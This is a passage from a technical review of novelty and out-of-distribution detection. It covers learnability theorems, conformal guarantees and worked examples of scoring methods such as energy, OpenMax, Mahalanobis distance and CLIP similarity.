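Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable even when known and novel inputs never overlap, if the source of novel inputs is otherwise unrestricted. Their proof covers families of rules with limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend the result to families of any size, using an argument that needs only the number line.

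Suppose known inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. In one situation, they are spread evenly over the interval, and every novel input equals 2. In each of the other situations, known inputs never fall in a tiny gap in the interval, and every novel input equals the same point inside that gap. If a method trains on 1,000 numbers and the gap is a millionth wide, the training data will almost certainly look the same with or without the gap. The method therefore accepts a typical point in the interval as known with about the same probability, p, in either case.

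Suppose 20% of inputs are novel. If they sit in a gap at that point, the method misses them with probability p, so its average error is at least 0.2p. If there is no gap, it wrongly flags a share 1 − p of the known inputs, so its error is at least 0.8(1 − p). Changing p lowers one of these bounds only by raising the other. They are equal at p = 0.8, where both are 16%, so the average error is at least 16% in some situation. A method that ignores its training data and accepts everything has an error of 20%. For a novel share of α, the lower bound is α(1 − α). Even a million training examples would not reduce it, because the set also includes situations with narrower gaps.

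*GradPCA* (2025) includes a simpler theorem about finished detectors. For any detector and any known source, some novel source reduces the detector to random guessing. A novel source does this if the detector flags its inputs no more often than known ones. The theorem does not show that such a source will ever occur in practice. *GradPCA* uses it to argue for redefining the task as flagging inputs that the known source cannot produce, because the model is likely to fail on them.

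### Conditions that make learning possible

The impossibility proofs depend on allowing a very wide set of situations, so narrowing the set can make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues show that if known and novel inputs never coincide, and the rules come from a large enough network of a standard type, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. A method can then memorise the inputs it trained on and flag all others, and with enough examples it will wrongly flag few known inputs. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a grey picture of a digit, 28 pixels by 28 with 256 shades per pixel, is one of about 10^1,888 possible pictures. No training set that could exist would be large enough for memorising to work.

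They also consider the case of finitely many known sources, such as a fixed set of image collections. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each known source, a single rule is close to the best both on that source's inputs and on every novel source in the set.

The condition closest to practice is the distance between novel and known inputs. In *far* novelty, every novel input differs from every known input by more than some fixed amount, as when a system that reads handwritten digits receives photographs of textures. Fang and colleagues show that a system with suitable rules can learn to detect far novelty if the inputs stay within a bounded region. A nearest-neighbour method, which flags inputs that lie far from all the training examples, is enough. In *near* novelty, the novel inputs resemble the known ones in style or content, as a zebra resembles other large animals photographed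 on the same plain. The known and novel sources may then overlap, and Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether near novelty can be detected.

### Letting the number of examples vary

All of these results require one schedule for every situation, which Garov and Chaudhuri call *uniform* learnability. In their *non-uniform* version, a method must still reach any target error in every situation, but it may need more examples for some known sources than for others, with no limit fixed in advance. The number of examples cannot depend on the novel source, because the method trains only on known inputs.

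Suppose the designers know that novel inputs always lie more than a distance τ from known ones. A method that accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags everything else will then never miss a novel input. Its only errors are false alarms, which become rarer as the examples cover more of the known source. The number of examples needed depends on how widely the known inputs are spread, so if the spread has no limit, no single number works for every source. But the designers do not need to know the number beforehand. They can test the method on fresh known inputs and keep collecting examples until false alarms are rare enough.

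The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's main results, all of which assume that known and novel inputs never coincide. The results about convex regions apply to inputs with two or more measurements.

| Further assumption | One number of examples for all known sources | Number may depend on the known source |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| Novel inputs keep a minimum distance | Possible if the known inputs have a limited spread | Possible |
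| The density of known inputs, or of novel inputs, changes smoothly | Possible if the known inputs have a limited spread | Possible |
| Known inputs fill a convex region (one with no dents or holes) | Impossible | Impossible |
| Known inputs fill a convex region and have a density, so they do not pile up on its edge | Impossible, even with a limited spread | Possible |

The results for smooth densities hold even when novel inputs lie right beside known ones. If the density of known inputs has to fall gradually to zero before the region of novel inputs begins, few known inputs lie near the border. A method can then flag regions with few known inputs without raising many false alarms.

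The non-uniform notion suits most practical work better. A team building one system has one known source of data. It can measure false alarms on held-out examples and collect more data if the rate is too high, so it doesn't need a sample size that would be enough for every source. The uniform notion matters more to someone who must set the sample size before seeing any data, such as a regulator who specifies how many images a manufacturer has to collect.

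Even when a fixed number of examples is enough, that number can be too large to be useful. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof for far novelty divides the region of known inputs into small cells and requires enough examples to reach every cell that matters. If the limit on the spread is ten times the minimum distance, their formula allows for up to 800 cells when each input has two measurements and about 10^18 when each has ten. A photograph has thousands of measurements. These are upper limits from one proof, and data that occupy only a small part of the region would need far fewer examples.

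### Controlling false alarms without knowing the unknown

A designer can limit false alarms without assuming anything about novel inputs by using a *conformal p-value*. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses this method in detail. Suppose the designer has a detector that gives each input a novelty score, and has set aside 999 known inputs, called calibration inputs, that were not used in training.

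1. The designer computes the novelty score of each calibration input.
2. When a new input arrives, the system computes its score and counts the calibration inputs that score at least as high. Call this count k.
3. The p-value is (k + 1)/1,000.
4. With a 5% threshold, the system flags the input if the p-value is 0.05 or less, which means that k is 49 or less.

For example, if 12 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.013 and the system flags the input. If 300 do, the p-value is 0.301 and the system accepts the input.

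If the new input is a known one from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50. This guarantee holds for any novelty score, however complicated the network that produces it.

The 5% is an average over all possible calibration sets. If the 999 inputs are unusually ordinary, the real false alarm rate will be higher. The real rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, or 2.2 points with 99 calibration inputs. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, though using them sometimes detects fewer outliers.

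Sharing one calibration set causes more trouble when someone pools many p-values to test whether a batch contains anything novel. Bates and colleagues show that a standard pooling test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time if the batch is large and three times the size of the calibration set. This happens because the test treats the p-values as independent, but an unrepresentative calibration set pushes them all in the same direction.

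These guarantees do not limit how many novel inputs a detector misses. A detector that assigns scores at random meets the 5% limit on false alarms but misses 95% of novel inputs. To limit misses, a designer needs some information about what novel inputs look like, and a catch-all hypothesis lacks that information too.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen class

We can sometimes estimate how often novel inputs will appear without knowing what they look like. Suppose an ecologist nets 20 insects and finds six species, with 8 insects from one species, 5 from a second, 4 from a third and one from each of the other three. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of species found exactly once by the number of insects. Here that is 3/20, so the chance that the next insect belongs to a species not yet found is about 15%.

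This works because three of the 20 insects are the only ones of their species in the net, so taking out an insect at random has a 3/20 chance of removing a species. If the insects arrived in random order, the last arrival is equivalent to a random pick, so 15% is a fair estimate of the chance that it brought a new species.

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input belongs to an unseen class requires a labelled sample from the same source as future inputs. The training set for Dietterich's insect classifier is not such a sample. It has 100 specimens of each taxon, so no taxon appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, although the nets used to collect insects bring up many other species.

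*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) connects this estimate to another conformal guarantee. Standard conformal classification outputs a set of labels, such as "elephant or hippo", that contains the true label at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The guarantee fails if the true label may be one the system has not seen. Xie and colleagues prove that the sets can then fall short of the chosen percentage by as much as the probability of an unseen label. In one of their examples, a system has 100 labelled inputs and the next label is new half of the time, so the sets contain the true label at most 50% of the time.

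Their method tests whether the input could belong to an unseen class, using p-values related to the Good–Turing estimate. If the test cannot rule this out, the method adds a "joker", which stands for every label not yet seen, to the set. This restores the 90% guarantee even when the number of possible labels is infinite. Adding the joker to every set would trivially cover all unseen labels, so the sets are informative only if the joker is rare.

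### Learning from unlabelled inputs

Ecologists also have many unlabelled photographs from the nets, some of which show unlisted species. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, combine a mixture of this kind with a clean set that contains only known classes. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and means that the result is close to the target with high probability. Dietterich is one of the authors.)

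Suppose 10% of the mixture is novel, and 80% of the clean inputs and 73% of the mixture have novelty scores below some threshold. Known inputs make up 90% of the mixture, so they account for 0.9 × 80 = 72 of the 73 percentage points. Novel inputs account for the remaining point, so a tenth of them score below the threshold, which would catch the other 90%. The algorithm picks the highest threshold that catches the target share of novel inputs, and it needs no labeled novel inputs to do so.

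The calculation divides by the novel share, which magnifies errors. A one-point error in the 73% changes the estimated miss rate by ten points when the novel share is 10%, and by a hundred points when it is 1%. If the algorithm is designed to catch 95% of novel inputs and the designer wants 95% confidence that it will catch at least 90%, the formula requires about 315,000 inputs in each set when 10% of the mixture is novel, and about 35 million when 1% is.

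The formula is conservative. In simulations where the target was to catch 98% of novel inputs, 10,000 inputs per set were enough for the algorithm to catch 97.5% on average when 10% of the mixture was novel. With 100 inputs per set and 1% of the mixture novel, it caught only 71%.

The designer must also know the novel share or an upper limit on it. Overestimating it preserves the detection guarantee but causes more false alarms. In tests on six standard datasets, overestimating the share by one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. With an accurate share and enough data, the guarantee holds even if the novelty score is poor, but a poor score causes many false alarms. A conformal p-value limits false alarms, but a poor score makes it miss novel inputs.

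The guarantee covers only novel inputs from the same source as those in the mixture. If next year's nets bring up a species that was absent this year, the guarantee does not apply. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues add that this kind of guarantee makes no sense when an adversary chooses the novel inputs.

The subtraction also assumes that the known inputs in the mixture resemble the clean ones. Suppose a classifier of indoor scenes is trained mostly on offices, with 5% bakeries, and is then used at a site where bakeries are common and a few photographs show mountains. A method that learns to tell new photographs from old ones may flag the bakeries. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, instead look for a rule that flags as many new photographs as possible while flagging no more than about 1% of the old ones. That limit allows flagging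 the mountains but not the bakeries, which make up 5% of the old photographs.

This approach assumes that some rule in the family separates novel from known inputs perfectly, and that every kind of known input at the new site also occurs in the old data. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that under a weaker condition, which earlier researchers had used for simpler changes, every method does no better than a coin toss in some situations, even though a perfect rule exists. They also analyse a simplified model with one known class. When novel inputs are rare and the known class has shifted a lot, their rule gets an AUROC above 0.9 with high probability, while the method that tells new data from old falls below 0.5.

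A theorem in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that unlabelled data cannot always distinguish novel inputs from a change in the known ones. Suppose a detector's threshold used to flag 5% of known inputs, and now 14.5% of unlabelled inputs exceed it. Either 10% of the inputs are novel and all of them exceed the threshold, along with 5% of the rest, or none are novel and the known inputs have changed. If the scores have the same distribution in both cases, no method can tell the cases apart without labels. To keep false alarms at 5% in case the known inputs have changed, the method must raise the threshold until it flags only about 34% of the inputs that exceeded the old one. If the 10% are novel, it then catches only about 34% of them, whereas the old threshold caught them all. The theorem covers only methods that use no labels, so checking a few of the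 flagged inputs by hand could still reveal which case applies.

### What the theorems leave undecided

Most of the positive results assume that known and novel inputs are separate, which designers cannot check before the novel inputs arrive. Separation also depends on how the system represents its inputs. Photographs of a zebra and an elephant never match pixel for pixel, but many detectors work from a network's last layer, where the two animals can be mapped to the same points. Known and novel inputs then overlap, and the overlap theorem applies. A well-trained network can also move classes apart, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that novel inputs may stay separate from known ones in such networks. No theorem establishes which will happen with a particular network and a particular animal.

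The negative results concern the worst case. In the proof with the line of numbers, the novel inputs sit in whichever gap the method handles badly. Real novel inputs such as zebras are not chosen to exploit a method's weaknesses, and Garov and Chaudhuri expect that an analysis of average cases would give more positive results. They also suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, but they leave this question for future work. The worst case is more realistic when someone is trying to fool the system.

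Learnability also concerns how well a learned detector does, compared with the best rule in a family, as the number of examples grows. It does not give the detection rate of a particular trained detector. Two detectors from equally learnable problems could catch 90% and 40% of zebras, and finding out which is which requires pictures of zebras.

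## How novelty detectors score an input

Most novelty detectors compute their score from an ordinary classifier, and designers usually set the threshold using known inputs alone, as with conformal p-values. The number of novel inputs a detector catches then depends on its score, and every score relies on an assumption about how novel inputs differ from known ones.

### The top softmax probability

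*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest score, the top softmax probability, as a baseline for other methods to beat. The paper did not claim that this probability is the actual chance that the network is right. A network trained to classify handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But the top probability was usually even higher for real digits, so a strict threshold could still separate most of the noise from most of the digits.

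They attribute the high figures to the exponential in the formula, which turns small gaps between raw scores into large gaps between probabilities. With three classes, scores of 1, 0 and 0 give a top probability of 58%, and scores of 3, 0 and 0 give 91%. They also measured how far the whole set of probabilities was from an even split, and the results closely tracked those from the top probability alone.

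The method assumes that a novel input gives the listed classes nearly equal scores. Chow's rule covers ambiguous inputs, which do produce such scores, but novel inputs may not.

### The energy score

The *energy score* keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. For raw scores s1 to sK, Liu and colleagues define the negative energy as

−E = ln(e^s1 + e^s2 + … + e^sK).

This score is the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by. The full formula includes a temperature setting, which is 1 here. A low value suggests novelty. The elephant with scores 10, 5 and 5 gets 10.01, and the zebra with scores 1, −4 and −4 gets 1.01, although softmax gave both 98.7%. The score also separates the two ties from the same table, giving 8.69 for the grey bulk at dusk and −2.31 for the wheelbarrow. For the real pair of pictures to which softmax gave 1.0 and 0.99, the values were 11.19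 and 7.11.

The logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the top raw score minus the negative energy. Both terms tend to be higher for known inputs than for novel ones, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the information each gives about novelty.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives known inputs high negative energy. Suppose an elephant photograph starts with scores of 0, 0 and 0. Training raises the "elephant" score and lowers the others by the same total amount. If the scores reach 4, −2 and −2, the negative energy rises from 1.10 to 4.00. This rise is a by-product, because training does not directly reward high negative energy for known inputs or low negative energy for other inputs. Adding 5 to every score would raise the negative energy by 5 but leave the usual training loss unchanged.

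The energy score also misses differences between images that the network's last layer ignores. The rest of the network condenses an image into numbers called *features*, and the last layer computes each class's raw score as a weighted sum of them. Suppose one feature responds to stripes but has zero weight for elephants, hippos and lions, because stripes never helped to tell them apart. A striped animal then gets the same raw scores, and so the same energy, as an unstriped one with the same other features.

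Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) show in *FEVER-OOD* that whenever a network has more features than classes, there must be directions in which the features can change without affecting the score. A network with 512 features and 10 classes has at least 502 independent directions of this kind. They propose adding a layer that reduces the number of features, and a training penalty that strengthens the last layer's response in the direction where it is weakest. The extra layer leaves the last layer with fewer directions it ignores, but any difference that the extra layer discards still cannot affect the score.

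### Open space risk and the 1-vs-set machine

Support vector machines, an older type of classifier, separate a class from the others with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. They assign everything beyond the boundary to the class, however far away it is. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) point out in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* that confidence in such a classifier grows with distance from the boundary. An input that resembles nothing in the training data can therefore get a label with very high confidence.

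Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, turned this complaint into a quantity. They call the region far from all known examples *open space*, and define *open space risk* as

(volume of open space labelled as the class) / (total volume labelled as the class).

They measure both volumes inside a large ball around the data, because otherwise they could be infinite.

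Suppose a system recognises elephants by height alone. The elephants in its training data are between 2.5 and 3.5 metres tall, the other animals are shorter than 1.5 metres, and the boundary is at 2 metres. If heights can go up to 100 metres, the system accepts a range of 98 metres, of which only 1 metre contains training elephants. It would classify a 40-metre crane as an elephant. If the other 97 metres count as open space, the risk is 97/98, or 99%. Adding an upper boundary at 4 metres cuts the accepted range to 2 metres and the risk to 50%.

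A classifier that accepted no input as an elephant would have no open space risk, but it would misclassify every elephant. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising open space risk plus a weighted measure of errors on the training data.

The *1-vs-set machine* trains a support vector machine for one class, then adds a second plane parallel to the first so that the class's examples lie between them. If t is the distance between the planes divided by the spread of the examples, the main part of the penalty is t + 1/t. This has a minimum of 2 when the planes just enclose the examples, and rises to 2.5 if the gap is twice or half as wide. Further terms let the designer give extra weight to the space beside each plane. The program moves the planes step by step to reduce the sum of the penalty and the training errors, then accepts only inputs that fall between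 them. With one machine per class, an input that no machine accepts is novel.

Two planes fully enclose a class only when the system records a single measurement, such as height. If it also records length, the accepted region is an endless strip, and the system still accepts an animal 3 metres tall and 500 metres long. Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, object that each class therefore occupies unlimited space. Scheirer and colleagues note that the strip's share of the ball shrinks towards zero as the ball grows. Both statements are true, but the shrinking share does not stop the system from accepting the 500-metre animal.

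A later method from Scheirer's group, the Weibull-calibrated support vector machine, makes the probability of belonging to a class fall as an input moves away from the known data. As Geng and Chen describe it, an initial model rejects any input with a probability below 0.001, and the remaining inputs must pass a second threshold. The recommended value for that threshold is half the problem's *openness*,

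openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)),

where the target classes are those the system has to recognise. For Dietterich's 54 insect taxa, this gives a threshold of 0.35 if all 1,200 or so American species might turn up, and 0.48 if all 76,000 species in the world might. The designer has to know roughly how many unlisted classes exist, which Geng and Chen say is usually not the case.

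### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced *OpenMax*, which replaces the softmax step with one that can also output "unknown". OpenMax treats the raw scores as a pattern. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the scores for hammerheads, great white sharks, whales and large fish, but hardly affects those for birds or baseballs. An unrelated picture may get a high hammerhead score without the rest of the pattern.

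Before the system goes into use, designers prepare a model of each class:

1. They collect the raw scores of every training image that the network classified correctly, and average them. The result is the *mean activation vector*, the typical pattern for that class.
2. They measure how far each of those images lies from the average.
3. They fit a curve called a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.

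The last step relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Mahdavi and Carvalho summarise its main result, which is that under suitable conditions the largest values follow one of three families of curves, whatever the distribution of the rest. Designers can therefore model the edge of a class without modelling its centre.

For a new input, OpenMax looks at the classes with the highest raw scores, ten in the original experiments. It uses each class's fitted curve to turn the input's distance from that class's average into a probability, F, of being an outlier. It then removes part of the raw score. With α classes under revision, the class in place i loses a share

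((α − i) / α) × F,

so the top class can lose the most. OpenMax adds up everything it removed, gives the total to a new "unknown" entry, and applies softmax to the longer list. (The formula printed in the paper's algorithm has 1 − F where this one has F, which would penalise the inputs closest to the average. The version here follows the paper's explanation.)

Suppose a zebra gets raw scores of 6 for elephant, 2 for hippo and 1 for lion, and OpenMax revises all three. Ordinary softmax gives "elephant" 97.6%. If the zebra's pattern is far from both the average elephant and the average hippo, with F at 0.99 for each, "elephant" loses 66% of its score and "hippo" loses 33%. The scores become 2.04, 1.34 and 1, and the amounts removed, 3.96 and 0.66, give "unknown" a score of 4.62. After softmax, "unknown" has 88% and "elephant" has 7%. An elephant with scores of 10, 5 and 1, whose pattern is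 close to the elephant average, would keep more than 99%.

The method's result depends on where zero falls on the scale of raw scores. If the zebra's scores are 1, −4 and −4 instead, with the same outlier probabilities, moving a share of each negative score to "unknown" raises that score and lowers the score for "unknown". "Elephant" then keeps 70%, and "unknown" gets only 26%. A final threshold on the top probability would catch this case. Bendale and Boult include one to handle a related case, in which an unfamiliar image has a pattern close to a class average but low scores overall.

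*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* proves that OpenMax limits open space risk, measured in the space of raw scores. The paper acknowledges, however, that OpenMax is unlikely to reject a new class that is only a fine variation on a listed one, such as another kind of shark. OpenMax also relies on some assumptions about novelty, because the paper recommends tuning its settings on training images plus a sample of images from outside the list.

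### Distance from the known classes

Another family of methods measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies. They compute the mean μ of each class's features and one covariance matrix Σ, a table of how the features vary together, shared by all the classes. The novelty score is the smallest value, over the classes, of

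(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the list of features for the new input. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 in the first counts as five standard deviations and the same difference in the second as half of one.

This assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by showing that such features would produce exactly the softmax formula. But other distributions can also produce softmax probabilities, so a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features. They also report that choosing the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as the network's own classification. This suggests the class centres are well placed, but novelty detection depends more on the edges of each distribution.

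Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether the features of each class were normally distributed and found that they were not. With thousands of images per class, a statistical test can detect departures from normality too small to matter, so this result alone does not show that the distance is a poor score.

#### The three-sigma rule on one measurement

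In *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) apply a Mahalanobis detector to drone radio signals. Their system converts each signal into a chart of power by time and frequency, which a neural network reduces to a list of features. They trained it on 18 drone types and held back six others as novel. Each trained type has its own mean, covariance and threshold. The threshold is the average distance of that type's signals from their mean, plus three standard deviations of those distances. The system assigns a signal to the nearest type if it is within that type's threshold. Otherwise, it puts the signal in a pool of unknowns, which it later sorts into possible new types.

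With one feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose type A has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and type B has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. If the readings follow bell curves, the distances within each type average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.60, so both thresholds are 0.80 + 3 × 0.60, or about 2.6.

| Reading | Distance from A | Distance from B | Result |
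|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.5 | 3.8 | type A |
| 56 | 3.0 | 2.8 | unknown |
| 58 | 4.0 | 2.4 | type B |
| 100 | 25.0 | 6.0 | unknown |

A classifier that only compared the two types would label the last reading, 56, as type B with near certainty. The reading is closer to A's mean in plain units but closer to B's relative to each type's spread, and it falls outside the thresholds for both types.

The paper's rule assumes that distances within a type are roughly normal, which would put 99.7% of known signals inside the boundary. In this example, the rule rejects about 0.9% of them instead of 0.3%, because distances cannot be negative and their distribution is lopsided. If each signal had many Gaussian features, the distribution would be more symmetrical and the assumption more accurate. No threshold helps detect a new drone type that also gives readings around 51.

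#### Dividing out the length

A plain Mahalanobis score can miss novel images that produce only weak features. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the score can depend strongly on the length of the feature vector, and divides each vector by its length before computing means, covariance and distances, so that only direction matters. This also brings the features closer to the Gaussian distributions that the score assumes. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the normalised version by using the variance of an input's distances to the class means.

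This correction discards the strength of the features, which the energy score relies on. Consider a photograph of an elephant in thick mist whose features all have half their usual strength. Its raw scores will be lower, so an energy detector may flag it. The direction of its feature vector is unchanged, so a normalised distance detector accepts it. Accepting the elephant is the better result, but the distance detector would also accept a novel animal whose weak features happen to point the same way.

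#### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues normalise the features in the same way, then score novelty by the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training image, without using bell curves. They used k = 50 for a network with ten classes and k = 200 for one with a hundred.

A larger k protects against stray training examples. Suppose the training features are single numbers, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and a stray 9.0. A new input at 8.9 is only 0.1 from its nearest neighbour but 7.6 from its second nearest, so it looks familiar when k is 1 and novel when k is 2. But if a class has fewer than k members, all of them will look novel, because the k-th nearest neighbour of each belongs to another class.

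*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets its threshold from the k-th neighbour distances within a reference set of known images.

This method still assumes that the network puts novel inputs away from the known ones. Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on the unmodified features of a standard classifier. Normalising the features and using a training method that pulls images of the same class close together were both key to making it work.

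Geng and Chen describe a variant that divides the distance to the nearest training example by the distance to the nearest example of any other class, and rejects the input if this ratio is above a threshold such as 0.8. Distances of 2 and 10 give 0.2, so the system accepts the input. Distances of 100 and 108 give 0.93, so it rejects an input that is far from every training example. But distances of 5 and 5.5 give 0.91, so it also rejects an input that lies between two known classes. The ratio therefore cannot distinguish novel inputs from ambiguous ones. It also depends on only two training examples, so a single stray example can change the result.

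### Density and reconstruction models

A *density model* learns how probable each input is and flags the improbable ones. Smyth used one for two antenna measurements. Modern versions are large neural networks trained on whole images. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found densities from such networks unreliable for detecting novel inputs, and they present the energy score partly as a way to avoid estimating densities.

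Even with a perfect density, a detector can accept abnormal inputs. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a normal run of 100 tosses has about 80 heads, but the single most probable sequence is all heads. That sequence is about a trillion times as probable as any particular sequence with 80 heads. A detector that flags improbable sequences would therefore accept 100 heads, although no one would expect that result from this coin. An image model might similarly assign a high density to a plain grey rectangle because it is smoother than any real photograph. Checking whether the density is typical of normal inputs, instead of only whether it is high, would catch both cases, much as a predictive check does.

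A *reconstruction model* compresses an input into fewer numbers, then reconstructs an approximation of the original from them. The novelty score is the difference between the original and the reconstruction. This assumes that the model can only reconstruct inputs like those it trained on. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a reconstruction component to a classifier and used reconstruction quality to detect abnormal inputs. Their method beat the top softmax probability on some tasks but not all.

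Suppose every training input has two measurements and the second is always twice the first, as in (1, 2) and (3, 6). A model can store each pair as one position along a line and rebuild it perfectly. Given (3, 0), it returns the nearest point on the line, (0.6, 1.2), and the error of 2.7 shows that the input is unusual. It rebuilds (300, 600) with no error, even if no training example had a measurement above 10.

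### Training on sample outliers

All the scores so far can work with a classifier trained only on known classes. Designers can also train the network on examples from outside those classes, which is called *outlier exposure*. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* argues that modelling everything normal is difficult, but that a network can learn useful signs of abnormality from some outliers.

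*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the original approach, in which training pushes the softmax probabilities for outliers towards an even split. With three classes, the penalty is the average of −ln(p) over the three probabilities. Probabilities of 98.7%, 0.7% and 0.7% give a penalty of 3.35, and an even split gives the minimum, 1.10. The network keeps its original list of classes, whereas a catch-all option would add an extra output.

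An even split does not fix the level of the scores. If an outlier gets 8, 8 and 8, its probabilities are perfectly even, yet its negative energy is 9.10, close to that of a clear elephant. Liu and colleagues therefore train on the energy directly, with two target levels. The penalty is

max(0, E − m_in)² for a known input, and max(0, m_out − E)² for an outlier.

If m_in is −9 and m_out is −3, the clear elephant's energy of −10.01 is already below m_in, so its loss is zero. An outlier with an energy of −7.11 is 4.11 below m_out, so its loss is 4.11², or 16.9, and training raises its energy until it reaches −3.

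Liu and colleagues took their outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing those that also appeared in the datasets of known classes. A team sorting stream insects would need its own outlier images, because photographs of cars would probably do little to help the network detect an unlisted mayfly. Isaac-Medina and colleagues describe ways to create outliers artificially. One samples points from the sparse edges of the known classes' features. Another generates unusual images with Stable Diffusion. The designer has to assume that real novelties will resemble these artificial ones.

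### Comparing an image with written class names

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model that learns from pictures and their captions together. It converts images and text into vectors (lists of numbers), and its training makes the vectors of a matching image and text point in similar directions. To classify a photograph, a designer writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of an elephant", and the system picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. Adding a class requires only a new phrase.

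The simplest novelty score applies softmax to these similarities and takes the highest probability. Suppose an elephant photograph has similarities of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.19 with the phrases for elephant, hippo and lion. Multiplying them by 100 before softmax, as CLIP's own classifier does, gives "elephant" a probability above 99.9%. A zebra with similarities of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.20 has a highest probability of only 58%, so a threshold can flag it as novel. But here too, softmax discards the overall level of the similarities. A wheelbarrow with similarities of 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06 gets the same probability as the elephant, although none of the phrases fits it well. A detector that used the highest similarity as its score would give the wheelbarrow 0.15 and the elephant 0.28.

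Written names also make it easy to lengthen the list. A designer who has no zebra photographs can still add "a photo of a zebra", along with thousands of other nouns, and flag any image that matches an added name better than the original three. The added names serve as a catch-all option, which works only if they cover the novel input or something like it. An insect that scientists have not yet named may have no suitable phrase. Because these models learn from captions, they can also respond to writing inside a picture, so a zebra beside a sign that reads "elephant" may match "elephant" better than it should.

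The table sets out what each method assumes, along with an input that would get past it.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes about novel inputs | An input that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | A trained classifier | They leave the listed classes nearly tied | A zebra with scores of 1, −4 and −4 |
| Energy score | The classifier's raw scores | They get low scores overall | A striped animal, if the last layer ignores stripes |
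| 1-vs-set machine | Examples of the class and of some others | They lie outside two parallel boundaries | An animal 3 metres tall and 500 metres long |
| OpenMax | Raw scores of correctly classified training images, plus some outside images for tuning | Their pattern of scores is far from every class average | An unlisted species of shark, if other sharks are listed |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and covariances of the features | They lie outside the bell curve of every class | A new drone type with a reading of 51 |
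| Nearest neighbours | Stored features of the training images | They land far from most known examples | A zebra that the network places among the elephants |
| Distance ratio | Stored features with class labels | They are not much closer to one class than to the others | A novel animal near the elephants and far from everything else |
| Density model | Enough data to estimate how probable inputs are | They are improbable | A run of 100 heads from a coin that favours heads |
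| Reconstruction model | A network trained to compress and rebuild known inputs | The network rebuilds them badly | The pair (300, 600) |
| Training on sample outliers | A collection of outside examples, real or artificial | They resemble those examples | An unlisted mayfly, after training on photographs of cars |
| Image-text similarity | A model trained on captioned images, and class names | They match the listed names poorly or about equally | A zebra beside a sign reading "elephant" |

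## What benchmark experiments found about novelty detectors

Each novelty score relies on an assumption about novel inputs, and a benchmark measures how well that assumption holds for one collection of them. The same classifier can therefore miss 1% of the novel images on one benchmark and 65% on another.

### How a benchmark works

To test novelty detectors, researchers either hold out some classes of a dataset or take novel inputs from a different one. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They then tested the classifiers on new pictures of those six classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer and dogs) and on pictures of the four held-out classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks). With ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, researchers more often treat every class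 as known and take novel pictures from elsewhere, such as close-ups of textures or photographs of plants.

Experimenters give every test input a novelty score and usually report two numbers, the AUROC and *FPR@95*. FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. Bhatti and colleagues use the same name for the share of known inputs flagged as novel when the detector catches 95% of novel ones, so figures from the two definitions are not comparable.

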